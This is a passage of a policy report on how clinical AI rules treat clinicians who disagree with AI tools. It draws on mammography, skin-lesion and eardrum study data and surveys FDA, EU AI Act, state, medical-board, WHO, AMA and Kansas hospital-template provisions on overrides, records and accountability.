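# What Clinical AI Policy Should Say About Clinicians Who Disagree with AI

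## What it means for a clinician to disagree with an AI tool

A clinician-AI disagreement occurs when an AI tool's output differs from the clinician's own finding or preferred course of action. The clinician may be a doctor, nurse or other health professional, and the tool may be anything from software that marks suspicious spots on a scan to a chatbot that answers questions about drug doses. Many of these tools are forms of clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. When there is a disagreement, someone has to decide whether the patient's care will follow the tool's output or the clinician's judgment, and hospitals and regulators increasingly write rules about that decision.

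In German breast screening, for example, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI system used at 12 screening sites. If a radiologist reads a set of images as normal but the software has rated them highly suspicious, the system shows an alert and marks the region concerned. The radiologist must then look again and accept or reject the alert. If either reader finally calls the images suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to call the woman back for tests.

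Among 260,739 women screened with the software, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts. They accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women involved had breast cancer. In the other direction, 8,032 examinations that the software had tagged as normal still went to a conference, and 20 of those women had cancer. These counts don't establish whether the radiologists or the software judged better, because a second radiologist also read every mammogram and might have caught some of the 204 cancers unaided, and a rejected alert often leads to no further test that would show whether the alert was correct.

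The word "disagreement" comes from arguments between people and fits software loosely. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) use it for any divergence between a tool's output and a clinician's judgement, without implying that the tool is an agent with beliefs. A clinician overrides the tool by acting against its output after seeing it, and defers to the tool by adopting its output in place of their own differing judgement.

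How many doctors are in a position to do either? The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, announced in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. But the underlying report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (March 2026), describes the 81% as "awareness or use". Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question, 72% named at least one use, and another 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Much of the use also differs from the German radiologist's. The most common use, at 39%, was summarizing medical research and standards of care, and only 17% of physicians reported using AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

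### Four combinations of right and wrong

When a question has two possible answers, such as melanoma or harmless mole, the clinician's answer and the tool's can combine in four ways. In *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) counted all four in an experiment where 109 clinicians first diagnosed images of skin lesions alone and later saw the tool's diagnosis. The table compares the clinicians' unaided diagnoses with the tool's.

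| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 853 (agreement) | 146 (disagreement) |
| **Clinician wrong** | 359 (disagreement) | 150 (agreement) |

The tool was right in about 80% of readings and the clinicians in about 66%, but the tool was wrong in 146 readings that the clinician had got right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) points out that a higher overall score means one side got more cases right, but does not show whether it got right every case that the other side did. A tool's better average therefore does not settle whether the tool or the clinician is right about a particular patient.

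The lower right-hand cell is false confirmation, where the clinician and the AI agree and both are wrong. It deserves as much attention as the disagreements, and a policy that applies only when the two differ will miss every case. Nothing in the encounter signals a problem, and the agreement may make the clinician more confident in the mistake. In the skin study, clinicians kept their wrong diagnosis in 131 of the 150 such readings. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, consider these errors exceedingly hard to detect and advise physicians to reach a decision before consulting the AI. Unless the clinician records this first judgement before seeing the output, nobody can tell afterwards whether the two agreed independently or the clinician deferred to the AI. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, argue that agreement with the tool needs justifying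 as much as disagreement does.

The table is too simple for many real diagnoses, which often have more than two possible answers. A doctor may suspect pneumonia and the tool may output heart failure when the patient has a clot in the lung, so choosing between them gives the wrong diagnosis.

### The numbers that describe a tool

Vendors and studies usually describe a tool's accuracy with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag.

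Neither figure is the probability that a particular alert is right. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of the tool's positive results that are correct in the population where it is used, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is there. Suppose a hypothetical tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 women, of whom 60 have breast cancer, roughly the rate at which the German programme found it. The tool would flag 54 of the 60, along with 994 of the 9,940 healthy women. Only 54 of its 1,048 alerts would be correct, a positive predictive value of about 5%. In a specialist clinic where 2,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease, the same tool would produce 1,800 correct alerts and 800 false ones, a positive predictive value of 69%.

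A radiologist who rejects most alerts in the screening programme may therefore be right to do so, while a colleague who rejected the same share in the specialist clinic would be discarding a lot of good information. Policies that quote a tool's "accuracy" without the setting in which it was measured give clinicians little help in judging its alerts.

People can also accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is called automation bias. It is hard to measure because a doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the tool might have made that mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) addressed this by also generating suggestions that the doctors never saw. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 consultations where they saw it and 19 of the 47 where they didn't.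 The difference suggests automation bias, but the numbers are small and chance could explain it.

### How disagreement differs between kinds of tool

Disagreement is clearest with image readers, such as the mammography software, because the clinician and the tool look at the same image and answer the same question, and a biopsy or later scan can often show which was right. The rate of disagreement varies widely. In the German programme, the software contradicted a normal reading in under 1% of examinations. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on eardrum photographs in which clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the tool's in 499 of 1,300 readings, though the test set excluded entirely normal ears.

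Risk scores and alerts estimate what may happen to a patient, such as the chance of developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, within hours. A nurse can't straightforwardly contradict a score of 30%, and a patient who stays well doesn't prove it wrong. The nurse usually disputes the alert, meaning the threshold the hospital has set for acting on a score, or the action itself.

Treatment recommenders help with choices that may have no single correct answer. Some work by prediction. For example, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) describes models built to forecast how patients with advanced lung cancer will fare on immunotherapy and so help doctors choose treatment. If an oncologist overrides such a tool and the patient does badly, nobody learns how the same patient would have done on the other treatment, so it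 is much harder to judge overrides by their outcomes here than with scans.

General language models, the technology behind chatbots, answer in conversation. The answer depends on what the clinician typed and left out, and rewording the question may change it. Often the clinician asks before forming any view, so there is no earlier judgement for the answer to differ from. The exchange may not be in the patient's record unless someone adds it.

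AI agents carry out steps in the clinical workflow as well as advising on them. It matters whether an order needs the clinician's approval or goes ahead unless the clinician stops it, because in the second case a clinician who disagrees but is too busy to stop the order looks the same as one who agrees. Oracle, a software company, sells an agent that drafts orders from the conversation between doctor and patient, for the doctor to review and approve. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), a review, treats drafting an order for approval and placing one autonomously as different levels of agency.

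A default can have a strong effect even with a simple algorithm. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which an algorithm identified patients with advanced cancer, and an order for a palliative care consultation (care aimed at comfort and symptoms) stood unless the clinician opted out and gave a reason. Of these patients, 44% had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care. The percentages can't show whether clinicians had already favoured such referrals but never got round to them, or whether some had doubts and let the order stand.

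In Utah, clinicians may stop reviewing some AI prescription renewals altogether. A chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions there, and ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every renewal but that the company expected to automate the process fully soon. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October the state's pilots covered four companies and two large health systems had signed on. Once no doctor reviews the order, disagreement can arise only later, when a pharmacist or the patient's own doctor notices the renewal. Most clinical agents still work under substantial human supervision, but *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) finds that existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should change as agents become more autonomous.

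### Why the two sides differ

Pozzi and colleagues argue that the right response depends on where a disagreement comes from, and they work through an invented case. A 75-year-old with a history of bleeding in the gut has a small clot in the lung. The tool recommends a full dose of blood thinners, and the doctor prefers to give nothing and watch closely. Several quite different things could lie behind this:

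- Different evidence: the tool has the scan, while the doctor has also seen that the patient is stable and heard about a bad experience with blood thinners.
- Different weighing of the same evidence: both take the earlier bleeding into account, and the doctor counts it more heavily.
- Different values or tolerance of risk: the tool's recommendation guards against another clot, and the doctor would sooner accept that risk than cause a major bleed.
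- Plain error: the doctor overlooks a second clot on the scan, or the software mistakes a blurred patch for one.

The first three need not be mistakes. More information may resolve a difference in evidence, but it will do little to resolve a difference in values, where the patient's wishes probably matter more than the accuracy of the clinician or the tool. Tools have no values of their own, but they reflect value choices made by people. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) notes that doctors typically weigh a missed disease and a false alarm differently because the consequences differ. Whoever sets a tool's alert threshold chooses a trade-off between the two, and a clinician who keeps overriding the alerts may want a different one.

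An AI tool's errors can be systematic. Prelaj and colleagues scored their models on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Models using routine clinical and blood data scored up to 0.77 on held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but only 0.55 to 0.72 on patients from a Chicago centre that did not. The researchers attributed the drop to differences between the patient populations. A hospital unlike the ones a tool was trained on should expect more disagreements in which its own clinicians are right.

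The clinician often can't tell which of these sources caused the disagreement, since many tools don't show what led to the output. This makes it difficult to write one rule for all disagreements, whether it favours the clinician, the tool or a second human opinion.

### Who writes the rules, and what they are for

Several bodies can write such rules, and their powers overlap. Device regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decide which tools can be sold and on what conditions. Legislatures can require human review, or waive existing requirements. Professional boards license clinicians and can discipline them. Health insurers decide what they will pay for, and liability insurers can attach conditions to a clinician's cover. The deploying organisation (the hospital, practice or health system that uses the tool) writes the policy its staff work under.

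These powers have conflicted in Utah, where state officials waived laws so that Doctronic could operate. The head of the state's medical licensing board told the Associated Press that the board learned of the programme from the news, and 11 of its members then asked the state to halt it. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, while some experts believe the FDA has authority over it.

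A clinician may also disagree with an insurer's AI tool. Health plans increasingly use AI to deny or reduce payment for care a doctor has ordered, and the doctor cannot override the plan's tool. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that AMA delegates resolved in 2026 to press for laws requiring plans to disclose the clinical logic behind these denials.

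A rule on disagreement has to serve two conflicting aims. One is to let clinicians who have examined the patient and see that the output is wrong act on their judgement without fear. The AMA leans towards this aim. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". The other is to give patients the benefit of a tool that may be right when the clinician is wrong. The German figures show roughly how many patients each aim could affect. Some of the 204 women whose cancers were found after a radiologist accepted an alert would probably have gone home with a normal result if radiologists could have dismissed alerts without a second look. Another 20 women with cancer would have gone home with a normal result if radiologists had been bound to accept the software's "normal" tag.

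## What current rules and policy templates say about disagreement

Rule-makers have mostly favoured the first of these aims. Texts ranging from those of the World Health Organization (WHO) to a policy template for Kansas hospitals allow clinicians to reject an AI tool's output, but they rarely specify when clinicians should do so, or how patients can still benefit when the tool was right. Some of these texts are law, some are an agency's advice about the law, and some bind nobody until a hospital adopts them. They also apply to different parties, and a duty on a software company does little to help a nurse who wants to dismiss an alert.

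### Duties on the companies that make the tools

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it without FDA clearance. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets that exclusion. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

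- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
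- It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

Under the first criterion, software that reads medical images is a device, no matter how well its results are explained. A company would need FDA authorisation to sell software like the German mammography system in the US.

The fourth criterion bears most directly on disagreement, because a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation has some way to judge whether to trust it over their own view. The FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, list the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that each output come with relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values. These patient details could settle some disagreements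 quickly. For example, a doctor who learns that the tool had no recent kidney test has good reason to prefer a dose that accounts for one.

But the criterion covers only what the developer intends and provides. A developer could meet it with background material that few clinicians ever open, and the criterion doesn't require clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation before following or rejecting it.

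The FDA has also relaxed its approach to software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Its 2022 guidance treated such software as a device. The 2026 guidance keeps that interpretation in principle, but the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. US clinicians will probably see more tools that offer a single answer and that the FDA has never reviewed. When a tool offers only one answer, a clinician who chooses any other plan is overriding it.

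The FDA does not consider software to meet the fourth criterion if it supports time-critical decisions, which a clinician must make before they can properly review the basis of the output. The agency links this position to automation bias, which it expects to increase when action is urgent. It divides the bias into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because the software gave no prompt). Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can therefore fall outside the agency's focus, while the same software predicting an event in the next 24 hours stays within it. The agency makes a similar distinction between advice on chronic back pain and advice on acute back pain after an injury.

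The FDA keeps products for urgent decisions under device regulation. That may make the output more reliable, but the clinician still can't check it in time. The guidance covers what counts as a device, not whether that clinician should lean towards the tool or their own judgement.

The FDA lists the guidance as final, but it is non-binding, like the agency's guidance in general. The criteria in the statute bind developers, but the FDA's interpretation of them is a recommendation. The agency reissued the document on 29 January 2026, replacing a version with the same title from 6 January, so a policy that cites it should give the full date. When hospitals buy software, they can ask whether the vendor has FDA authorisation or relies on the exclusion. If the vendor relies on the exclusion, the FDA has probably not examined the tool, and the hospital should ask for the information that the fourth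 criterion calls for.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to come with a way to override them. Most diagnostic and treatment software counts as high-risk because EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Article 14(4) requires the provider, broadly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to supply it so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it in any particular situation or "disregard, override or reverse the output". They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much a provider must do.

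Article 14 requires that people be able to reject an AI's output. A provider that supplies a working reject button has met a good part of that requirement, even if a hospital's procedures make the button too slow to use. The article sets no rule on whether the clinician's view or the tool's should prevail. Article 14(5) comes close to a second-opinion rule, under which a disagreement with the AI must go to another human clinician, but it applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent rule for medicine.

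These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices, so Article 14 does not bind the makers of those devices in December 2026. The Act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed deferring it to 2 August 2028 at the latest, in a package called the digital omnibus. Systems for triaging emergency patients are on a separate list. Their original date was 2 August 2026 and the proposed one is 2 December 2027, so a hospital that uses one of these systems should check the amended text. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. If legislators accept that, policy writers will have to look for the power to override in the EU's device rules.

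The UK has no counterpart to Article 14. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI tools with a medical purpose under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which place general safety requirements on manufacturers and predate most of this technology. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. Under the 2002 regulations, a British clinician's power to override an AI tool depends on professional standards and the policies of the organisation using it.

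### Duties on hospitals and insurers

Article 26 of the AI Act covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, and applies on the same timetable as Article 14. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The authority requirement could be important in a dispute. If a hospital leaves a nurse to watch an alert system overnight but lets only a senior doctor dismiss its alerts, the nurse arguably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires.

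Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, where the logs are under their control. These logs can record what the system put out and when, but they may not record what the clinician thought beforehand or why they rejected the output. A hospital that relies on the logs alone might therefore know that its staff disagreed with a tool but not why. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and report serious incidents.

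In the United States, the federal rule implementing section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly every hospital. They must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools for patient care decisions that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The compliance date for these duties was 1 May 2025. When it issued the rule, the Department of Health and Human Services listed what it would consider in judging a hospital's efforts, including the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools.

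The rule has no procedure for individual disagreements, but it affects them. Some older formulas for kidney function adjust for race and can make a Black patient's disease look milder than it is. A doctor who sets the adjusted figure aside helps the hospital meet its duty to make reasonable efforts, and a hospital that discouraged such overrides would find it harder to show that it had made those efforts. Overrides can also create unequal treatment if clinicians accept a tool's recommendation for one group of patients and reject it for another. The duty does not specifically require hospitals to count overrides by patient group, so many may never find out whether this is happening.

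Some state laws regulate the insurer's tool rather than the clinician's. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances, and the insurer's software may not make the denial. This gives the treating doctor a human reviewer to disagree with, but no power to override the plan. The AMA wants similar protection more widely. In earlier principles, it urged that insurers' automated systems should not override clinical judgement or eliminate human review of individual cases. Its delegates adopted more detailed policies in June 2026. According to the AMA, these policies oppose autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for physician review of coverage, and the association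 will press for audits of insurers' tools, including after significant changes to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines.

The NHS England standard DCB0160 requires health organisations in England to manage the risks of the software they deploy. Each organisation must identify hazards, record them in a log and appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician who takes responsibility for the assessment. Wrongly following or overriding an AI output is the kind of hazard that belongs in the log. The standard leaves each organisation to identify these hazards and decide how to address them, so a trust can comply without a specific rule on disagreement.

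### Duties on clinicians

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose members license and discipline US doctors, has the fullest statement on what doctors should record. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) holds physicians responsible for the final decision whether or not they follow the AI. It says they should document why they reject an AI recommendation and have a rationale when they follow one. Following a recommendation without a rationale may fall short of the standard of care (what a reasonably competent clinician would have done, the test in negligence cases) even if the patient does well.

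Few other texts ask physicians to give reasons both for following an AI's output and for rejecting it. The FSMB's approach is consistent with Jongsma and Sand's view, and it gives a reviewer something to examine after a false confirmation. A written rationale seems reasonable for a cancer diagnosis, but it would be burdensome for a hospital doctor who may dismiss dozens of drug warnings in a shift, and the FSMB does not set a threshold below which a reason is unnecessary. It also does not ask physicians to record a first judgement before they see the output, so they may work out a rationale afterwards to fit the AI's answer.

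The FSMB's document is advice to its member boards. It becomes enforceable only through a state's own rules or disciplinary decisions, though a doctor facing a complaint should expect the board to know it.

Texas and Illinois laws require clinicians to review AI output. Since September 2025, Texas practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates, following state medical board standards, and tell patients about the AI. An Illinois law on AI in therapy, passed in August 2025, bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan or recommendation it generates. These duties imply that clinicians can reject the output, but clinicians can also fulfill them by reading it and agreeing. Neither law specifies what happens when a clinician disagrees with the AI and their employer would prefer that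 they agree. Utah, by contrast, has used waivers to relax its rules for AI prescription renewals.

The UK's General Medical Council (GMC), which registers and disciplines doctors, applies its general standards to AI. The January 2024 version of *Good medical practice* makes doctors responsible for their decisions and requires them to keep records of clinical findings and decisions, and to act promptly if they think patient safety is at serious risk. A serious or persistent breach can put a doctor's registration at risk. These duties apply to a doctor who overrides a tool just as they apply to one who ignores a colleague's advice. But a doctor could satisfy the duty to keep records with a note that gives the diagnosis and the reasons for it without mentioning that a tool had suggested something else.

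### Advice from the WHO and professional bodies

The WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) holds that humans should remain in control of medical decisions, and calls for arrangements that ensure a clinician can override an AI system. It also suggests software that ranks several options instead of giving one. A ranked list lets a clinician choose the second option without rejecting the tool, so the suggestion is in some tension with the FDA's newer tolerance for single recommendations.

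The same document says there is no clear rule for deciding which is right when a competent doctor and a competent machine reach different conclusions. A doctor gains nothing from a machine they ignore, but deferring to it may weaken their authority and accountability. The WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle text, images and other kinds of data, warns that automation bias may lead clinicians to overlook errors they would otherwise have caught, or to hand difficult choices to the model. Neither document is legally binding. A hospital can cite both to support giving clinicians the power to override AI, but they contain little about how clinicians should use that power.

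AMA policy has developed similarly. The AMA traces its current position to principles its board approved in November 2023. In 2024 its delegates adopted a policy calling for a qualified human who can intervene or override in nearly all medical decision-making. The policy also said that the greater the potential harm, the earlier in the patient's care a physician should apply their own judgement to the AI's recommendation. This is more specific than most texts because it ties the timing of human judgement to the risk, though it gives no times or categories.

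Under the June 2026 policies, the AMA will also work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for how decision support tools should cite and evaluate evidence. Henry reports that this may include showing physicians how strong the evidence behind a recommendation is. That information could help a physician choose between their own plan and the tool's, but the announcement contains no procedure for making the choice.

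In August the association published AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which it released, as Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reported, in partnership with the Digital Medicine Society. It lists five enduring responsibilities of physicians, among them clinical judgement and the responsible use of technology, and it expects physicians to intervene when technology fails an individual patient. It also wants the profession to preserve enough independent expertise to oversee AI as the technology improves. These are reasonable aims, but a hospital lawyer could not turn them into a rule for a night shift without deciding nearly everything afresh. (The AMA deals with liability in a separate framework.)

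AI agents create a harder problem because an agent that completes several steps alone could seriously harm a patient before a clinician can intervene (Vaidya, 2026). *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the AMA's October framework, which requires evidence and sustained high performance before an agent performs clinical functions. The framework's four questions include which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. For these tools, deciding which tasks to permit serves much of the purpose that an override serves elsewhere, and an organisation has to do it before switching the agent on.

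The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has so far relied on voluntary guidance. In September 2025 it published advice on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. The advice covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, bias and training, but has no separate heading for disagreement. CHAI followed with playbooks for health systems in 2026, and the trade magazine 24x7 reported that these would also help hospitals earn a voluntary certification that the Joint Commission was still developing. If that certification includes a requirement on overrides, it could influence US hospitals more than anything the AMA publishes, because hospitals already organise much of their compliance work around Joint Commission surveys.

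### Wording from a hospital template

In August 2026, the Kansas Health Institute (KHI), a nonpartisan research organisation, published its *AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* with funding from the non-profit arm of the Kansas Hospital Association. A hospital ticks the provisions it wants on a checkbox form, adds modules for the kinds of AI tool it uses and asks its lawyers to review the result.

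The module on predictive alerts and decision support has the clearest wording. If the hospital ticks the relevant box, clinicians can reject any of the AI's alerts or recommendations "without penalty", and they don't have to record why. The hospital can tick two further boxes, one requiring the chief medical officer to review patterns of overrides periodically and the other ruling out treating a risk score as a clinical determination by itself.

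The module on diagnostic and radiology AI has a different line: "AI outputs may not be used to delay or override clinical judgment." KHI's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), a guide to filling in the form, explains that when the clinician's assessment differs from the output, "the clinician's judgment governs". KHI advises virtually all hospitals to adopt the diagnostic line, and most to adopt all three boxes on overrides.

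This provision is clearer than any of the laws above about who decides, but it gives very little weight to the possibility that the tool is right. A radiologist must review the AI's output, and after that their own view prevails. The provision does not require them to look at the images again, as radiologists in the German programme had to do after an alert. A hospital could add that step and still leave the final decision to the radiologist.

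The protection from penalties appears in the module on alerts and decision support but not in the one on diagnostic AI. KHI defines clinical decision support broadly enough to include many diagnostic tools, so a hospital that adopts both modules probably protects its radiologists too. But a hospital that uses AI only to read scans might adopt only the diagnostic module, which would give its radiologists the final say but no protection from penalties for using it. The template's general ban on retaliation doesn't clearly cover them, because it protects people who report violations of the policy rather than people who override the AI.

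One checkbox in the core policy requires clinicians to apply independent judgement and not to defer to AI output without critical review. Other checkboxes list sanctions for breaking the policy, from verbal counselling to termination. A hospital that ticks all of these could discipline a doctor for following a tool too readily but not for overriding it carelessly. That may be a sensible way to counter automation bias, but a hospital should choose it deliberately rather than arrive at it by ticking boxes on different pages.

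The template gives mixed instructions on records. Clinicians may override the AI without recording a reason, yet the core policy has a box requiring them to document when and how AI informed a clinical decision. KHI also supplies a sample sentence for the patient's record, which describes the AI as one input among several and the decision as "made independently by the attending physician based on full clinical assessment". The wording is the same whether the physician agreed with the tool, overrode it or deferred to it. Reviewers could therefore use it to count how often staff used the tool, but not how often they disagreed with it or which side was right. The claim of independence may also be false if the physician saw the output before forming a view.

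KHI has a reason for waiving explanations. Its guide warns against workflows that penalise overrides, explicitly or implicitly, and a compulsory text box after every dismissed alert could easily become such a penalty. The guide also advises hospitals to decide which uses need an entry in the medical record, to avoid unnecessary paperwork. But the FSMB asks physicians for the explanation that the template waives, so a physician who relies on the hospital's policy and writes nothing could later have to account to a state board for the missing rationale. Until a board settles the matter, it is safer for a hospital to ask for a short reason when a physician overrides a recommendation on diagnosis or treatment, and to waive it for routine alerts.

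The template also sets no deadline for responding when staff report an AI error, and no rule for what happens to the patient in the meantime. It has a blank for whom staff should contact, and gives a charge nurse, then the chief medical officer, as an example. KHI wants hospitals to name a role there so that staff know whom to call when an output conflicts with clinical judgement.

The AMA's *How to develop AI policies that work for your organization’s needs* includes a model policy that organisations can download and adapt.

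### What is settled and who can fill the gaps

The table sets out how far these texts answer the questions that a policy on disagreement has to cover.

| Question | What exists | What is missing | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a clinician override the output? | Yes, according to the WHO, the AMA and KHI; the AI Act will require it of products it covers | A workable override for agents that act without approval | Regulators for the product, organisations for the tasks they permit |
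| When should they? | KHI lets the clinician's judgement govern in diagnosis | When to look again or ask a colleague; checks on cases where both agree | Organisations, tool by tool |
| How fast must someone resolve it? | The FDA treats tools for time-critical decisions as devices; KHI has a named contact | Deadlines, and a default course of action until someone decides | Organisations |
| What record should they leave? | The FSMB wants reasons for following or rejecting; KHI waives them for overrides | One consistent duty, and a first judgement | Medical boards for the duty, organisations for the form |
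| What protects them? | KHI rules out penalties inside the hospital | Protection from boards, courts and future employers | Legislatures and boards; organisations for their own discipline |

Organisations can fill many of these gaps themselves. Without anyone's permission, a hospital can name the person who resolves a disagreement, set a deadline, decide which tools call for a second look and promise not to punish good-faith overrides. It is also better placed than a regulator to set the deadline. KHI notes that in small hospitals one person often holds several roles. A national rule that a second specialist must respond within ten minutes might suit a city teaching hospital but be impossible to meet at night in a rural one.

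A hospital can promise not to discipline a nurse for an override, but it cannot stop a licensing board from investigating the nurse or a patient from suing. It also cannot decide whether a physician must give the board a written reason. Only a legislature or the boards themselves can do these things, and they can also bind an insurer whose tool a doctor disputes.

Hospitals have only partial control over the design of the software. They can ask vendors for a screen that records the clinician's judgement before showing the AI's output, or for a log that separates overrides from unread alerts. A large health system may get these features, but the KHI guide warns that departments may have little power to negotiate when the AI is embedded in a platform the hospital already uses. A small hospital also can't easily change its records system over one missing feature. A regulator could require such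 features from every vendor.

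## Who turns out to be right when clinicians and AI disagree

The Kansas template lets the clinician's judgement govern whenever it differs from a diagnostic tool's output. Whether that is good for patients depends on how often clinicians are right in those cases. Most studies don't report this, because they compare overall accuracy with and without AI and don't analyze disagreements separately.

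When a clinician and a tool assess the same cases, any gap in their accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree, because the cases where they agree add equally to both scores. Suppose the tool gets 100 more cases right than the clinician out of 1,000. The tool might have been right in 100 disagreements and the clinician in none, so every override would have been a mistake. Or the tool might have been right in 300 and the clinician in 200, so the clinician had the better answer two times in five. The accuracy gap is the same, but quite different policies would be reasonable for the two tools.

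### Disagreements about eardrums

In October 2026, Yi and colleagues published one of the more detailed counts. Their tool sorts endoscope photographs of the eardrum into chronic otitis media (defined here as a visible hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum), or neither. Three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents diagnosed the same 100 photographs twice, the first time unaided. Three months later, they saw the photographs in a new order with the tool's answers, but without confidence scores or explanations.

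Clinicians got 64% of the 1,300 readings right at first and 90% with the tool's help, while the tool alone was right on 95 of the 100 photographs. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the tool's answer in 499 readings. They accepted the tool's answer in 395 of these, and 379 of those final diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and 33 of those final diagnoses were correct.

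| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 300 | 500 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Correct unaided | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% | 64.1% |
| Correct with the tool | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| First diagnosis differed from the tool's | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Accepted the tool's answer | 50 (66%) | 157 (84%) | 188 (80%) | 395 (79%) |
| Correct after accepting | 48 of 50 | 152 of 157 | 179 of 188 | 379 of 395 |
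| Correct after rejecting | 11 of 26 | 14 of 30 | 8 of 48 | 33 of 104 |
| First errors corrected (all readings) | 48 | 155 | 181 | 384 |
| Correct diagnoses lost (all readings) | 15 | 11 | 20 | 46 |

Yi and colleagues don't report how often each side was right in the 499 disagreements, but their other counts let us calculate a range. Clinicians started with the correct diagnosis and gave it up in 13 disagreements, and started with it and kept it in another 28 to 33. (The second count is a range because up to five of the 33 successful rejections may have involved switching to a third answer.) The clinician's first diagnosis was therefore right in 41 to 46 disagreements. Over all 1,300 readings, the tool was right 402 more times than the unaided clinicians, so it must have been right in 443 to 448 of the disagreements. Neither was right in the remaining 5 to 15.

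In this test, the clinicians would have done better by always deferring to the tool. They would have been right in 89% or 90% of the 499 disagreements, compared with 8% or 9% if they had always overridden it. They actually accepted the tool's answer in some cases and rejected it in others, and reached the correct diagnosis in 412, or 83%.

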